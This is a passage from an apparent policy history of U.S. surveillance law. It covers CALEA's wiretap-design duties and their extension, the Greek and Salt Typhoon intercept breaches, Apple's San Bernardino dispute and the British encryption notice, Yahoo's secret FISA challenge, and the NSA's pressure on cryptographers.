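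The new law covered a company's help with a particular tap. No court had decided whether a company also had to design its network to allow tapping, because the question rarely came up while calls ran over copper wires owned by a local monopoly. By the early 1990s there were many more phone companies, and mobile phones and call forwarding had made it harder to isolate a target's calls.

FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress in March 1994 that a survey had found 91 cases in which technology had impeded an authorised wiretap. Some people doubted that there was a problem, so the FBI surveyed police forces again and found 183. In 54 of them, mobile networks had too few ports to run all the taps police wanted. The committee saw the details on condition that they not be published, so outsiders could not check the count. But Congress's auditors had also found real difficulties, and the telephone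 industry's chief spokesman conceded that new services would probably defeat some wiretaps.

The companies and the FBI were already working on solutions in a joint committee. The House Judiciary Committee wanted a statute anyway, because participation in the joint committee was voluntary and nobody could enforce its recommendations.

### What a carrier must be able to do

CALEA gives carriers (companies that transmit communications for the public) four duties. A carrier must be able to:

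- isolate one subscriber's communications from everyone else's and let the government intercept them as they happen
- isolate call-identifying information, such as the numbers a subscriber dials, if it is reasonably available
- deliver both to a place away from the carrier's premises
- do all this without alerting the subscriber or exposing other people's communications.

The act does not itself authorise wiretaps. Police need a court order or other lawful authority, and an employee of the carrier must activate any interception inside its switching premises, so police cannot do it remotely.

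Those duties are too general to guide the design of a telephone switch, and Congress left the engineering to industry. A carrier that follows a standard published by an industry association counts as compliant, a protection known as a safe harbour. Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to write a better one.

The industry published its first standard in December 1997. The FBI complained that it left out capabilities police needed, while privacy groups said it gave police too much. The FCC added most of what the FBI wanted, a court sent several items back in 2000, and the FCC restored them in 2002. By then the basic duty to build in wiretapping was no longer in question, and the two sides were arguing over which signals a switch should report.

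### Who pays

Congress authorised $500 million over four years, mostly to convert existing equipment. The rules for each kind of cost are different.

| Cost | Who pays | If the government does not pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Converting equipment installed by 1 January 1995 | The government, if it agrees to | The equipment counts as compliant until the carrier replaces or significantly upgrades it |
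| Making newer equipment compliant | The carrier, unless the FCC finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable | After such a finding, the carrier counts as compliant |
| Capacity for more simultaneous taps | The government, if it agrees to | The carrier counts as compliant |

Because of the rule for old equipment, the act's requirements would have reached most of the network even if Congress had never funded it. The old switches would have stayed exempt, but carriers would eventually have replaced them with equipment that had to comply.

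### Who won the limits

The first limit bars law enforcement from requiring any specific design or prohibiting any feature or service. This was mainly a win for the telephone industry, and the House Judiciary Committee listed it among the ways the bill addressed industry's concerns. Early versions of the bill would have kept a service off the market if police could not tap it. Under the final version, a carrier may launch a service that it cannot reasonably make tappable. The industry had some bargaining power because an FBI proposal in 1992 had found no sponsor in Congress and the bureau needed the companies to admit that the problem was real.

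Information services, such as email and online services, are exempt from the design duties but must still cooperate with wiretap orders. Earlier proposals had covered every provider of electronic communications, which the committee said "meant every business and institution in the country". Jerry Berman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation testified for a coalition of computer companies, communications companies and public-interest groups. The committee named Lotus Notes, Microsoft Mail and other products as examples of exempt software, and said it wanted the exemption to cover future software of the same kind.

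The third limit is that a carrier has to decrypt a message only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier that offers encryption but keeps no key therefore doesn't have to decrypt its subscribers' messages. The committee presented this limit as a protection for subscribers, and the fight over Clipper had probably made a stronger decryption requirement hard to pass.

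In return for the design duty, Freeh supported these and other privacy provisions, including a new requirement that the government get a court order before collecting records of whom people emailed. The compromise was less popular among Berman's allies, many of whom opposed any wiretapping bill, and Berman soon left to found a separate organisation.

### Broadband in, messaging out

Ten years later the FBI, the Justice Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend CALEA to the internet. They appeared to face a major obstacle, because the House Judiciary Committee had named internet service providers among the exempt services.

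In 2005 the FCC extended the act to broadband providers with their own networks and to internet telephone services that connect to ordinary telephone numbers. It relied on the act's definition of a carrier, which lets the FCC include any transmission service that replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", if that is in the public interest. The committee had apparently meant a service that replaced the telephone for a substantial part of the public. The FCC decided that a service only had to replace some of what a subscriber used the telephone line for, and broadband qualified because people had used the line to dial up the internet. Email and websites that run over the connection stayed exempt.

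Universities and other groups sued because the FCC had just classified broadband as an information service under a different statute. In June 2006 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the extension two to one. The majority deferred to the FCC's reading because it thought the term could reasonably have different meanings in the two statutes. The dissenting judge thought the exemption for information services plainly covered broadband. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference to agencies but said earlier decisions based on it would stand.

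Officials had much less success with messaging. In 2010 the Obama administration was preparing a bill that would have required encrypted email and internet calling services to be able to carry out wiretap orders. A later version would have fined companies that failed to comply, but the effort lost momentum after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of NSA surveillance in June 2013. In 2014 FBI director James Comey asked Congress to update CALEA, but a year later the administration decided not to seek a law. Senators drafted or introduced bills in 2016 and 2020 that would have required companies to produce readable data, but none came to a vote.

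The wording of the exemption helps explain the difference. The FCC could argue that broadband was a new kind of telephone line, but it had no comparable argument for messaging, because Congress had written "electronic messaging services" into the definition of an exempt service. Officials therefore needed a new statute. Apple cited the act's limits in 2016 for much the same reason.

### The same capability in other countries

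European governments adopted similar duties at about the same time. In January 1995 the Council of the European Union approved a list of interception requirements that closely resembled the FBI's. The European standards body ETSI then wrote technical standards for handing intercepted calls to the authorities, and manufacturers built the capability into equipment they sold worldwide. The coordination effect from Arthur's work on technology applies here, because once there is demand for the feature in most large markets, a manufacturer saves little by leaving it out, and another government can require it at low cost.

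Other countries required wiretapping access without adopting the American limits. Russia's system connects the security service directly to carriers' networks, so no carrier employee has to approve each tap. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers require communications companies, including messaging services, to be able to remove encryption that the companies themselves applied. A 2018 Australian law also covers messaging companies, although it forbids the government from demanding a "systemic weakness".

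### Greece, 2004 and 2005

The first well-documented abuse of a built-in intercept function took place in Athens in 2004, when intruders planted software in Ericsson switches that belonged to Vodafone Greece. The switches included an intercept function, but Vodafone had not bought the management program that would normally operate it and log every tap. The planted software used the function directly to copy calls to a set of prepaid phones. It targeted about a hundred people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis.

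Nobody noticed the planted software until early 2005, when a fault in it disrupted text messages. Vodafone removed the software before the police could trace who was listening, and the Greek privacy regulator later fined the company €76 million. Greek prosecutors came to suspect American intelligence, but no court has established who was responsible.

The case shows that outsiders can use a lawful intercept function against the people it is meant to protect. It is weaker evidence against CALEA, because the statute's rules on authorisation and employee control address some of what went wrong. But the intruders bypassed such controls by working beneath the software that would have applied them.

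### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the press disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into American carriers. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reports at least eight victims. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* describes breaches of nearly all the major American carriers over several years. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports that the government had heard four years earlier that weak security had made the situation "perilous".

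In November 2024 the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records, obtained the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied some information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. Beijing could use that information to learn whom the United States was watching. According to press reports, the hackers also gained access to the wiretap systems themselves.

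The public evidence does not establish that CALEA gave the hackers their way in, although many commentators concluded that it had. According to the FCC, the group exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which a network can have with or without an intercept function. The agencies did not say in their statement that the hackers had recorded calls with the carriers' own intercept equipment, as the intruders in Athens had. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that the law makes any break-in elsewhere in the network more dangerous, because it requires carriers to maintain systems that are unusually valuable to a spy.

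Government systems that receive surveillance data have the same problem. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a suspected Chinese breach of one of its networks. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reported that the system held records from taps that log phone numbers but not conversations. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reported that the bureau later classed the breach as a "major incident".

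### Who has to secure the network

In January 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to keep hackers out. It relied on section 105, the provision on employee control. The House committee's draft of that section covered only "court ordered or lawfully authorized interception", but the final act requires lawful authority for "any interception" inside a carrier's switching premises. The FCC took this to mean that carriers must also prevent unauthorized interceptions by anyone. It said they were unlikely to do so without basic precautions throughout their networks, such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws.

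A new FCC majority rescinded the ruling in November 2025 by two votes to one. It objected that the act mentions switching premises and not whole networks, that "interception" means capturing a communication in transit, and that the FCC had to make rules before it could enforce anything. It also pointed to the carriers' voluntary promises to fix flaws faster, tighten access and share information about threats. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), issued with two other trade groups, welcomed the decision. *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) dissented, arguing that Salt Typhoon had exposed how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses.

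The majority's point about switching premises is a fair reading of the text, but its confidence in voluntary promises seems less justified. In 1994 the House Judiciary Committee refused to rely on voluntary cooperation for wiretapping because nobody could enforce it, and nobody can enforce voluntary security promises either. Carriers are now legally required to provide the wiretapping capability and to follow older rules on who may activate it, but CALEA gives them no general duty to secure the rest of the network.

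The rescission also has a procedural problem. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a July decision by Congress's auditors, concluded that the rescission was a rule and that the FCC should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. The decision does not restore the January ruling, but it strengthens the case of members who want a vote on the matter.

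Congress has so far considered only voluntary measures. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, September 2026) describes a bill from Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Ted Cruz. A working group of officials and companies would have 18 months to write best practices for carriers to follow voluntarily. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 18 November, but the Democrats, who take control of the Senate in January, boycotted the meeting. *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026) describes the bill's fate as uncertain.

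### Why the duty and its exceptions lasted

CALEA meets the tests of a durable norm better than anything in the encryption dispute, though the law required carriers to adopt it. It has lasted through five changes of president. After the Salt Typhoon hacks, the FCC argued over network security but did not change carriers' duty to build in wiretapping.

Few people try to repeal this statute, partly because statutes stay in force by default and partly because so many organizations have adapted to it. Manufacturers have built the wiretapping function into their products, engineers have standards for how it should work, and police forces have planned their budgets and routines around it. Adding the capability was the expensive choice in 1994, but removing it now would cost money and disrupt investigations, which makes this a case of path dependence in Pierson's narrow sense.

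The exceptions gained supporters in a similar way. Because messaging companies had no duty to design for wiretaps, Apple and WhatsApp could offer encryption that the companies cannot undo, and well over a billion people came to use it. Ending the exemption in 1995 would have upset a few software companies, but today Congress would have to break or withdraw products that its own members use. In December 2024, in response to Salt Typhoon, federal cybersecurity officials advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which depends on the exceptions that the FBI had spent years trying to narrow.

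A sceptic could argue that the exceptions survived only because Congress rarely passes anything controversial. Evidence from Britain and Australia supports this view. Both countries had the same messaging apps and security worries, but their governments can usually count on a majority in the lower house, and both passed laws that cover messaging.

Deadlock does not fully explain why the exceptions survived, because Congress passed major surveillance laws in 2001, 2008, 2015 and 2018, and none of them removed the exceptions. The 2018 law, which allows agreements with foreign governments over access to data, even bars those agreements from requiring providers to be able to decrypt. The Obama administration also dropped its own bill before Congress could block it. The FCC extended the statute to broadband without a vote in Congress, so deadlock would not have protected messaging if the statute's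 wording had been vaguer.

The American system probably made the exceptions hard to repeal, and repeal became unattractive once companies and users depended on them. AI companies' usage limits are mostly set by contract, so the American system doesn't make them similarly hard to remove.

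## How Apple's dispute with the FBI set a practice without a ruling

In September 2014 Apple released iOS 8, an iPhone operating system, and said it could not unlock phones running it. Before then, Apple could copy much of the data on a locked phone, and it did so when a court ordered it to. In a typical request, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (2013), the US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York asked a court to make Apple bypass the lock screen of an iPhone that drug agents were holding.

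iOS 8 encrypted most of a phone's contents with a key that the phone derives from the owner's passcode and a secret number in its chip. Apple keeps neither. Its website told customers that it was therefore "not technically feasible" to answer warrants for data on these phones. Google announced the next day that new Android phones would also encrypt their contents by default, although it did not require this of manufacturers until late 2015, and then only for faster phones.

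The change did not cover iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Many iPhones backed up to iCloud every night, and Apple held the keys to those backups, so police with a warrant could still get the data.

### The San Bernardino order

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died later that day in a shoot-out with police. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c that belonged to the county health department. The FBI had a search warrant and the county's consent, but no passcode. It obtained the phone's iCloud backups, but the latest was from 19 October. The county had reset the iCloud password soon after the attack, which ended any chance of a new backup.

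On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help. She acted on the government's application alone, before Apple had argued its side. Apple was to supply software that would:

- bypass the auto-erase function, which, if Farook had switched it on, would make the data permanently unreadable after ten wrong passcodes
- let the FBI send passcodes to the phone electronically instead of tapping them in
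- remove the delays that the phone's software imposed between wrong guesses.

This software would have let the FBI guess the passcode quickly, but it would not have decrypted anything itself. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values, and the phone's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds to check each one, so a computer could have tried them all in about 13 minutes. A six-digit passcode would have taken up to 22 hours.

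iPhones run only operating systems that carry Apple's digital signature, so the FBI could not simply write the software itself. Apple's 2014 statement was therefore accurate but incomplete. The company had no key to the phone, but it could still weaken the lock. Prosecutors quoted the statement back at Apple in the US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016).

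Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused to comply in an open letter that compared the software to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. Prosecutors replied that the order concerned one phone. They said Apple could load the software on its own premises, let the FBI send its passcode guesses remotely, and destroy the software afterwards.

That offer addressed the risk of theft better than the prospect of another court order. In its reply to the government, Apple (2016) quoted an engineer, Erik Neuenschwander, who estimated that adapting the finished software to another phone of the same model would take only minutes. FBI director James Comey had told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases. There were already other cases when Zwillinger (2016), a lawyer for Apple, wrote to a Brooklyn judge who had asked about similar requests, the day after Pym's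 order. The press reported that about a dozen phones were involved.

### A law of 1789 and a gambling case of 1977

Pym's order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, which allows federal courts to issue "all writs" (formal court orders) "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", provided that these are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Judges use the act to fill gaps in statutes. For example, one statute lets a court summon a prisoner as a witness but does not cover where the prisoner sleeps if the testimony lasts two days, so the court can decide.

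The leading case on whether courts can order outside companies to help investigators is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating illegal gambling and wanted to use a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled on a line. No statute then covered pen registers. The Supreme Court held that a judge could order the telephone company to help, after weighing three factors that Apple and the FBI argued over in 2016.

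| Factor | The prosecutors' case | Apple's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How close the company is to the matter | Apple wrote the software that was blocking the search and controlled every update to it | Apple did not own the phone, could not read its data and had no link to the crime |
| How heavy the burden is | A software company would write some software, and could ask for its costs | Engineers would have to build and test a weaker operating system that put every customer at risk |
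| Whether the help is necessary | Technicians from Apple and the FBI had found no other workable method | The government had not shown that no other agency could open the phone |

The argument about burden mattered most for later cases. In 1977 the Supreme Court noted that the telephone company regularly used pen registers itself, to detect fraud, so it could hardly find the request offensive. Apple could answer that it had never built anything like the software the FBI wanted, but only until it wrote that software. The next judge would then see a company that had a working tool and needed only a few minutes to use it. Each act of compliance would have made the next order easier to justify, which is path dependence in Pierson's narrow sense. Apple's fear of a precedent was therefore reasonable, even if no court ever published an opinion.

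Apple also argued that a court should not grant powers that Congress had withheld. It cited the exceptions in CALEA and the years in which the FBI had asked Congress for wider powers without getting them. Prosecutors answered that CALEA covers communications in transit, while the data on Farook's phone was in storage. They added that Congress's failure to legislate proved little, since it may have been content with the powers courts already had.

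The prosecutors had a respectable case on the wording of CALEA, but they did less well at explaining the limits of their theory. Apple asked whether a court could also order a drug company to make drugs for lethal injections, and complained that the government never answered in its brief. Apple also argued that an order to write code would compel it to speak, relying on the principle from the encryption cases that source code is a form of speech.

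### A contrary ruling in Brooklyn

The Brooklyn judge, James Orenstein, who was a magistrate judge like Pym, ruled first. Prosecutors in a methamphetamine case wanted Apple to get past the passcode on a suspect's iPhone, and on 29 February Orenstein (2016) refused to order it. He held that the All Writs Act did not permit such an order and that, even if it did, the discretionary factors weighed against one. Congress had considered this kind of power and had not granted it, and he thought a court could not treat every gap Congress left as permission to act. He also rejected the government's claim that Apple's objection was only about public relations.

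Apple won in Brooklyn even though the facts should have favoured the government. The suspect's phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could have opened it with its existing method, without writing new software. If the act did not cover that, it was unlikely to cover the software that Pym had ordered. But a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Prosecutors asked a district judge to overrule Orenstein, then dropped the request in April because someone had given them the passcode.

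### How the FBI got in

Pym had set a hearing for 22 March. The day before, prosecutors told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later they reported that the method had worked. *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) cancelled the original order and denied both sides' motions as moot, so Pym never decided whether her order had been lawful.

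In 2018, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* that the FBI had been close to a solution when it went to court. One FBI unit handled phones in criminal cases, while another developed hacking techniques, many of them classified, for national security work. The head of the second unit believed that a long-standing policy drew a "line in the sand" against using such techniques in criminal cases, and said that nobody had asked him about Farook's phone. After managers were asked for any kind of solution at a meeting on 11 February 2016, he began calling vendors. He already knew that one of them had done almost 90 per cent of the work needed to open that model, and he asked it to finish. The vendor presented a possible method on 16 March and demonstrated it to FBI leaders on 20 March.

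The government told a court that only Apple could help while a vendor known to the FBI was close to a working method for unlocking the phone. The inspector general found no false testimony, because the FBI did not yet have a working method and its leaders did not know about the vendor. But he faulted the FBI unit that had advised that Apple's help was necessary without first checking with outside vendors. Necessity is one of the three factors from *New York Telephone*, so a judge who knew about the vendor might well have told the government to wait.

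EFF (2018) took the inspector general's report as support for its long-held suspicion that the FBI wanted a legal precedent more than the phone. There is good evidence that one official had that attitude. The head of the first unit admitted that he was frustrated when the case against Apple collapsed, and that he had complained to his colleague about bringing in a vendor. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official whose concerns led to the inquiry, had worried that he was keeping quiet about a solution in order to win in court. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had hidden one. Hess had also told a deputy to ask "everyone else" in the division, which suggests that the preference for a lawsuit was not shared across the bureau. The FBI disputed part of the account and said that the vendor had developed the method without prompting.

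### A failed bill and a market for unlocking

In April 2016, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft bill to settle the question by statute. A company that received a court order would have had to produce data in an "intelligible" form or provide the technical help needed to make it intelligible. Like CALEA, the draft said officials could not require or prohibit a specific design, but this would have meant little because a company could comply only by choosing a design whose encryption it could undo. The White House declined to back the draft, security experts attacked it, and the senators never formally introduced it.

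Law enforcement agencies instead paid private companies for ways to unlock phones. Comey hinted that the FBI had paid more than $1 million to open Farook's phone, while Feinstein later put the price at $900,000. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that the vendor was Azimuth Security, a small Australian company. Prices for ordinary police work fell fast. By 2018 an American company, Grayshift, was selling a $15,000 box called GrayKey that police could try on 300 phones, and the Israeli company Cellebrite offered a competing service. In 2020 the research group Upturn counted more than 2,000 American police agencies that had bought such tools.

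These tools depend on flaws that Apple has not yet found, and Apple keeps finding and fixing them. In July 2018 it released an update that shut off data through an iPhone's charging port an hour after the owner last unlocked the phone, which blocked the usual way of connecting a GrayKey. The vendors then looked for new flaws. Police access is therefore unstable and can fail on the newest models. It also requires the phone itself and costs money each time. But Apple does not have to build anything, and police cannot use the tools on millions of people at once.

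The next public confrontation also ended without a ruling. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Attorney General William Barr publicly demanded that Apple unlock the gunman's two iPhones, and President Trump joined in. Apple handed over iCloud data but refused to weaken the phones' security. The Justice Department never took Apple to court, and in May 2020 the FBI announced that it had unlocked the phones without Apple's help.

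### The backups that Apple could still read

Apple had given the FBI Farook's iCloud backups without argument, and its readiness to supply such data made its refusal to help unlock phones easier to defend. In January 2020, Reuters reported that Apple had planned about two years earlier to encrypt backups so that it could no longer read them, but had dropped the plan after the FBI objected. Reuters could not establish why. Apple may have feared another fight, or worried that customers who forgot their passcodes would lose their photographs.

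In December 2022, Apple launched Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional iCloud setting, first in the United States and then elsewhere. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), by the community news site anoni.net, ADP moves the keys for device backups, photos, notes and most other iCloud data to the customer's devices, while Apple keeps the keys for email, contacts and calendars. The FBI said it was deeply concerned, but no American agency is publicly known to have tried to force Apple to withdraw the feature.

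### The British order

British ministers had a power that the FBI lacked. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company may not reveal the notice. Australia's 2018 law includes a power with the same name, though Australian agencies have mostly relied on voluntary requests.

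Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that Apple was issued the notice in January 2025. *The Washington Post* revealed it the following month. By most accounts, it demanded access to encrypted iCloud data anywhere in the world. Computer Weekly later described a court document, based on "assumed facts", in which the notice extended beyond Advanced Data Protection (ADP) to everything customers store in iCloud. The parties were relying on assumed facts because the government would not confirm what had happened.

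Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain in February 2025. New customers could no longer turn it on, and Apple told existing users they would eventually have to turn it off. Apple repeated that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, says Apple "effectively complied" by withdrawing the feature. That seems right for British customers, since Apple can again read most of the data they store and hand it over under a warrant. But the withdrawal would not have met a demand for access to data in every country.

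Apple also sued in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office at first wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025 and revealed the parties and the legal power in dispute. Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, then brought their own claim.

The strongest pressure on the British government came from the US government. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review, and Trump compared the demand to something you hear about in China. In July the *Financial Times* quoted a British official who said that the vice-president was "very annoyed" and that the Home Office would have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data.

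After Gabbard's announcement, the Home Office served a new notice in September, according to a *Financial Times* report that the tribunal's three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), recount in their latest ruling. Campaigners believe that the new notice covers only users in Britain. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that the Americans were no longer pressing Britain to withdraw its demand. If those reports are right, the American intervention protected Americans but did not change the position of British users.

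The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Secrecy still limited what outsiders could learn about Britain's demand. In February, Britain's information regulator, the ICO, had decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office did not have to confirm or deny that it held information about a notice. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the details further with Congress.

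On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, highlighted the judges' remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew this. The judges inferred that officials had authorised some of the leaks to newspapers, so hostile readers would learn little from official confirmation. The contents of the notice remain secret.

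The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful. They expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027, including Apple's argument that the act gives ministers no power to regulate the security features a company offers. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability to help that it has used for years. That description fits Apple's standard storage reasonably well, but not ADP, whose purpose is to remove that ability. As of late November, new British customers still could not turn ADP on, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

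### What kept the practice in place

American phone makers still design products to which they hold no key, and Apple still refuses to write software that defeats its own locks. This practice meets two of the tests for a durable norm fairly easily. Google adopted default encryption, and WhatsApp finished encrypting its users' messages a week after Pym cancelled her order. It has also outlasted several changes of president. Trump called for a boycott of Apple in 2016 and attacked the company again in 2020, yet in 2025 his administration defended Apple's encryption against an ally.

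It is less clear how much refusing hurt Apple. A Pew survey in February 2016 found that 51 per cent of Americans wanted Apple to unlock the phone and 38 per cent did not. The refusal was therefore unpopular, but there is little sign that Apple lost customers over it. Britain made refusing riskier by outlawing it. Apple kept its promise never to build a back door, but its British customers lost the protection the promise was meant to give them.

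U.S. courts have not settled the question raised in 2016 of whether the All Writs Act allows a judge to make a company write software to defeat its own security. No appeals court reviewed either case. The practice has held anyway, which suggests that something other than law supports it.

Apple's refusal was necessary, because compliance would have created the tool the FBI wanted and weakened the argument, in every later case, that creating it was too great a burden. Support from rivals probably mattered less. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others gave Apple political cover by filing a brief on its side, but the FBI could not have turned to another supplier, as the Pentagon could in 2026, because only Apple could sign software for an iPhone.

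Apple's commercial interest is hard to separate from its convictions. Prosecutors said that Apple was protecting its brand. Apple replied that none of the about 1,793 advertisements it had run worldwide since October 2014 had promoted its ability to block police requests. That claim was narrow, because the Apple website statement that prosecutors quoted included the words "Unlike our competitors, Apple cannot bypass your passcode", and by 2019 Apple was advertising privacy on billboards. Refusal in America suited Apple's business, so the episode cannot show what Apple would have done otherwise. In Britain, continued refusal would have meant breaking the law or leaving a large market, and Apple gave up the feature.

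The best explanation for why the dispute faded is that the FBI found ways to unlock phones without Apple. This ended the San Bernardino case before Judge Pym could rule, and the Justice Department had little reason to sue over Pensacola once its own technicians were making progress. Unlocking tools are much less useful against Advanced Data Protection (ADP), Apple's end-to-end encryption for iCloud, because they require one of the suspect's devices, and investigators often want the data without alerting the suspect. Britain, the government that pressed Apple hardest, also did so over cloud storage. But the United States has had ADP since 2022 with no known order against it, so the lack of an alternative does not cause a confrontation by itself. Britain also had a statute written for the purpose, while the FBI relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, and a Brooklyn judge had ruled against that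 use of it.

American phone encryption therefore depends partly on the hackers Apple is trying to shut out. If Apple fixed the last flaw they could exploit, the FBI would have a strong reason to return to court, where Apple could tell the judge that it had gone more than a decade without building what the FBI wanted.

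## Secret orders and voluntary agreements

Apple published its refusal within a day of Judge Pym's order, so the rest of the industry could follow the dispute and take sides. Yahoo had fought the government over customer data eight years earlier, and hardly anyone outside the case knew. Yahoo's defeat nevertheless influenced other companies while the details were still secret, because the government could tell them about it.

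### Yahoo's challenge, 2007 and 2008

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let senior officials order a company to help monitor people they believed to be outside the United States, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo, then one of the largest email providers, received such orders in November and refused. It argued that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, partly because they could lead to surveillance of Americans. The government took Yahoo to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret.

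Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the government in April 2008 and refused to suspend his order during an appeal. When Yahoo still did not comply, the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At the minimum rate, Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and about $446 million after eight. Yahoo began to comply in May.

Yahoo lost its appeal that August. The review court agreed that the company could defend its customers' rights, but held that the government did not need a warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence work and that its safeguards made the surveillance reasonable. In January 2009, the court published an edited opinion that omitted Yahoo's name. *The New York Times* identified the company in June 2013, and the threatened fine became public in September 2014, when Yahoo obtained the release of about 1,500 pages of court papers.

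*The Washington Post* reported at that point that officials had used the ruling to persuade other technology companies that the courts had tested and upheld these demands. The cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe depends on companies seeing who else has joined. In this case the government spread the news, and it had an incentive to tell companies that Yahoo had lost but no reason to tell them how long Yahoo had resisted or what it had argued.

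The ruling may not have changed many companies' decisions. According to an internal NSA timeline, Microsoft began supplying data in September 2007, before Yahoo's challenge began. Google and Facebook followed in 2009. By then Congress had passed a replacement statute that set out the companies' duties and protected them from lawsuits, so the two might well have complied without hearing about Yahoo's case.

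### What companies changed after 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that described this surveillance. That October, the *Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were also copying traffic between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres, apparently without the companies' knowledge.

Companies that had kept quiet now competed to show their independence from the government. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft encrypted the links between their data centres or sped up plans to do so, and in January 2014 Yahoo made encrypted connections the default for its email. Later that year, Apple decided to encrypt iPhones by default. Five companies, including Yahoo, asked the surveillance court for permission to publish how many national security orders they received. The government settled in January 2014 by letting them publish the numbers in broad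 ranges, and Congress wrote a version of that settlement into law in 2015.

These practices spread among rivals and survived later changes of president. They also suited companies worried about losing foreign customers, so the disclosures may have mattered mainly because they made customers care. None of the companies stopped obeying the surveillance orders, but it became the norm to encrypt more, report what the law allowed and challenge secrecy in court.

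Yahoo's later conduct suggests how weak such a norm can be when customers can't observe it. In October 2016 Reuters reported that the company had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for information that American intelligence officials wanted. According to Reuters' sources, Yahoo's executives chose not to fight the government's order partly because they expected to lose. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the sources were right, the company's defeat in 2008 made a second challenge less likely, which is a modest example of path dependence in Pierson's narrow sense.

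### Academic cryptographers and the NSA

The NSA had tried long before this to get researchers to accept limits voluntarily. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, to warn that its cryptography papers and conferences might break the arms export rules. He did not mention his employer, and the agency said he had written on his own initiative.

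The letter frightened people anyway. At Stanford, Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, consulted the university's lawyers and then presented two students' papers himself at a conference that October to spare the students the legal risk. Researchers at MIT stopped mailing their paper on RSA, which became the best-known public-key method, until lawyers had cleared it.

In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. If he discussed the device, he could go to prison for two years. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a voice scrambler. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order in June and the Seattle order in October.

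The agency's legal position was also weak. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, began to argue for a compromise. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system, with Davida dissenting.

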